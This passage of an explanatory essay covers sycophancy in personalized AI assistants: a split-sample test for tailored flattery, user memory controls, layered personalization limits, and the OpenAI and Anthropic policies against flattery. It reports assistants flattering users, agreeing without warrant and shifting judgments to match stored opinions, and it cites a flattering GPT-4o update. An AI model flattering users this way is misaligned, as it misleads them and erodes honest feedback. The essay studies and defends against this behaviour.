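This measure can raise false alarms. Suppose 1,000 users each get 20 test questions, and the true rate of unwarranted agreement is 30% whichever record the assistant sees, so nobody is receiving tailored flattery. Chance alone will still make the 50 users with the largest differences appear to get about 30 percentage points more unwarranted agreement with their own records. Testers can avoid this by using ten questions to find the worst-affected users and the other ten to measure the effect, since a difference due to chance will disappear in the second set.

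The test detects flattery whatever its cause, but it requires real people's memories. A developer would need their consent, and volunteers may differ from other users.

### What users can inspect and change

ChatGPT and Claude already let users read and edit their stored memories. A user can correct a mistake, such as a note that she wants to leave graduate school when she has since decided to stay. She can also switch memory off entirely, but then she has to repeat her allergies, her deadlines and anything else she wanted the assistant to remember.

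A personal reward is harder to inspect. A user would learn nothing from seeing 32 numbers, and if the developer has trained a model's weights on her ratings, deleting the ratings won't remove their influence. A short list of personal weights is easier to manage because the developer can reset it to the population average.

The system could also ask before acting on what it has inferred: "You often prefer encouraging replies. Should I use a gentler tone? I'll still point out the problems." If the user says no, the system can correct its inference. If she says yes, she has agreed only to a change of tone, so the system should not change its assessment.

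Such controls do little to prevent flattery when the assistant has correctly learned what the user likes to hear. A user who enjoys being told she is right has no reason to delete the memory that leads the assistant to tell her so.

### Published bounds and rules

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale propose three levels of control over personalized language models. Governments set restrictions that nobody may remove, for example on illegal content. The organizations that provide a model can add their own restrictions and requirements. Users then tailor the model within those bounds.

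Flattery is mostly legal, so this scheme lets the provider decide whether to limit it, but doesn't specify what the limit should be.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to flatter users or always agree with them. The facts in its answer to an objective question should not depend on the user's phrasing. The assistant may acknowledge why someone holds a view but should not change its own position merely to agree. When people ask for a critique of their work, it should give constructive feedback instead of handing out praise.

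Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy and avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. The constitution rules out even white lies, though Claude may choose what to emphasize and put things kindly. Users can change how Claude delivers criticism, for instance by asking for harsh feedback.

Both companies thus let a user's preferences affect how the assistant answers more than what it judges to be true or good, much like the division between style and accuracy. OpenAI's rule about phrasing could also apply to stored records. If the wording of a question shouldn't change the facts in the answer, a memory of the user's opinions shouldn't change them either.

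A written rule doesn't ensure the behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Whose judgment the limits impose

One objection to these limits is that they replace the user's judgment with the developer's, but this applies to some safeguards much more than to others. Asking better questions about a user's taste and waiting for more evidence both respect her judgment. The exchange test requires judging only which agreement was unwarranted.

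The agreement penalty and the accuracy gate impose more, because somebody has to decide when a user is wrong. If the claim is about antibiotics, the developer can rely on evidence that anyone can check. The penalty shouldn't apply to contested moral questions, such as how to honor one's parents, because they have no such standard, and the objection would be valid if it did. On those questions, the assistant can instead reason openly from the user's stated values.

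A developer that sets no limit isn't neutral either. If it maximizes thumbs ratings, it has chosen to treat the user's momentary approval as her preference, even though she may also have said she wants honest criticism. When her ratings conflict with that stated wish, following the wish overrides her less than following the ratings does.

That answer fails for someone who always says she wants praise and rewards it. The limits deny her something, and she may go to a competitor that offers it. But the assistant can still give her much of what she wants without deceiving her. If the novelist asks for the most glowing review her book could receive, the assistant can write it as fiction, tell her it is fiction, and not let her thumbs up for it change how it judges her next chapter.
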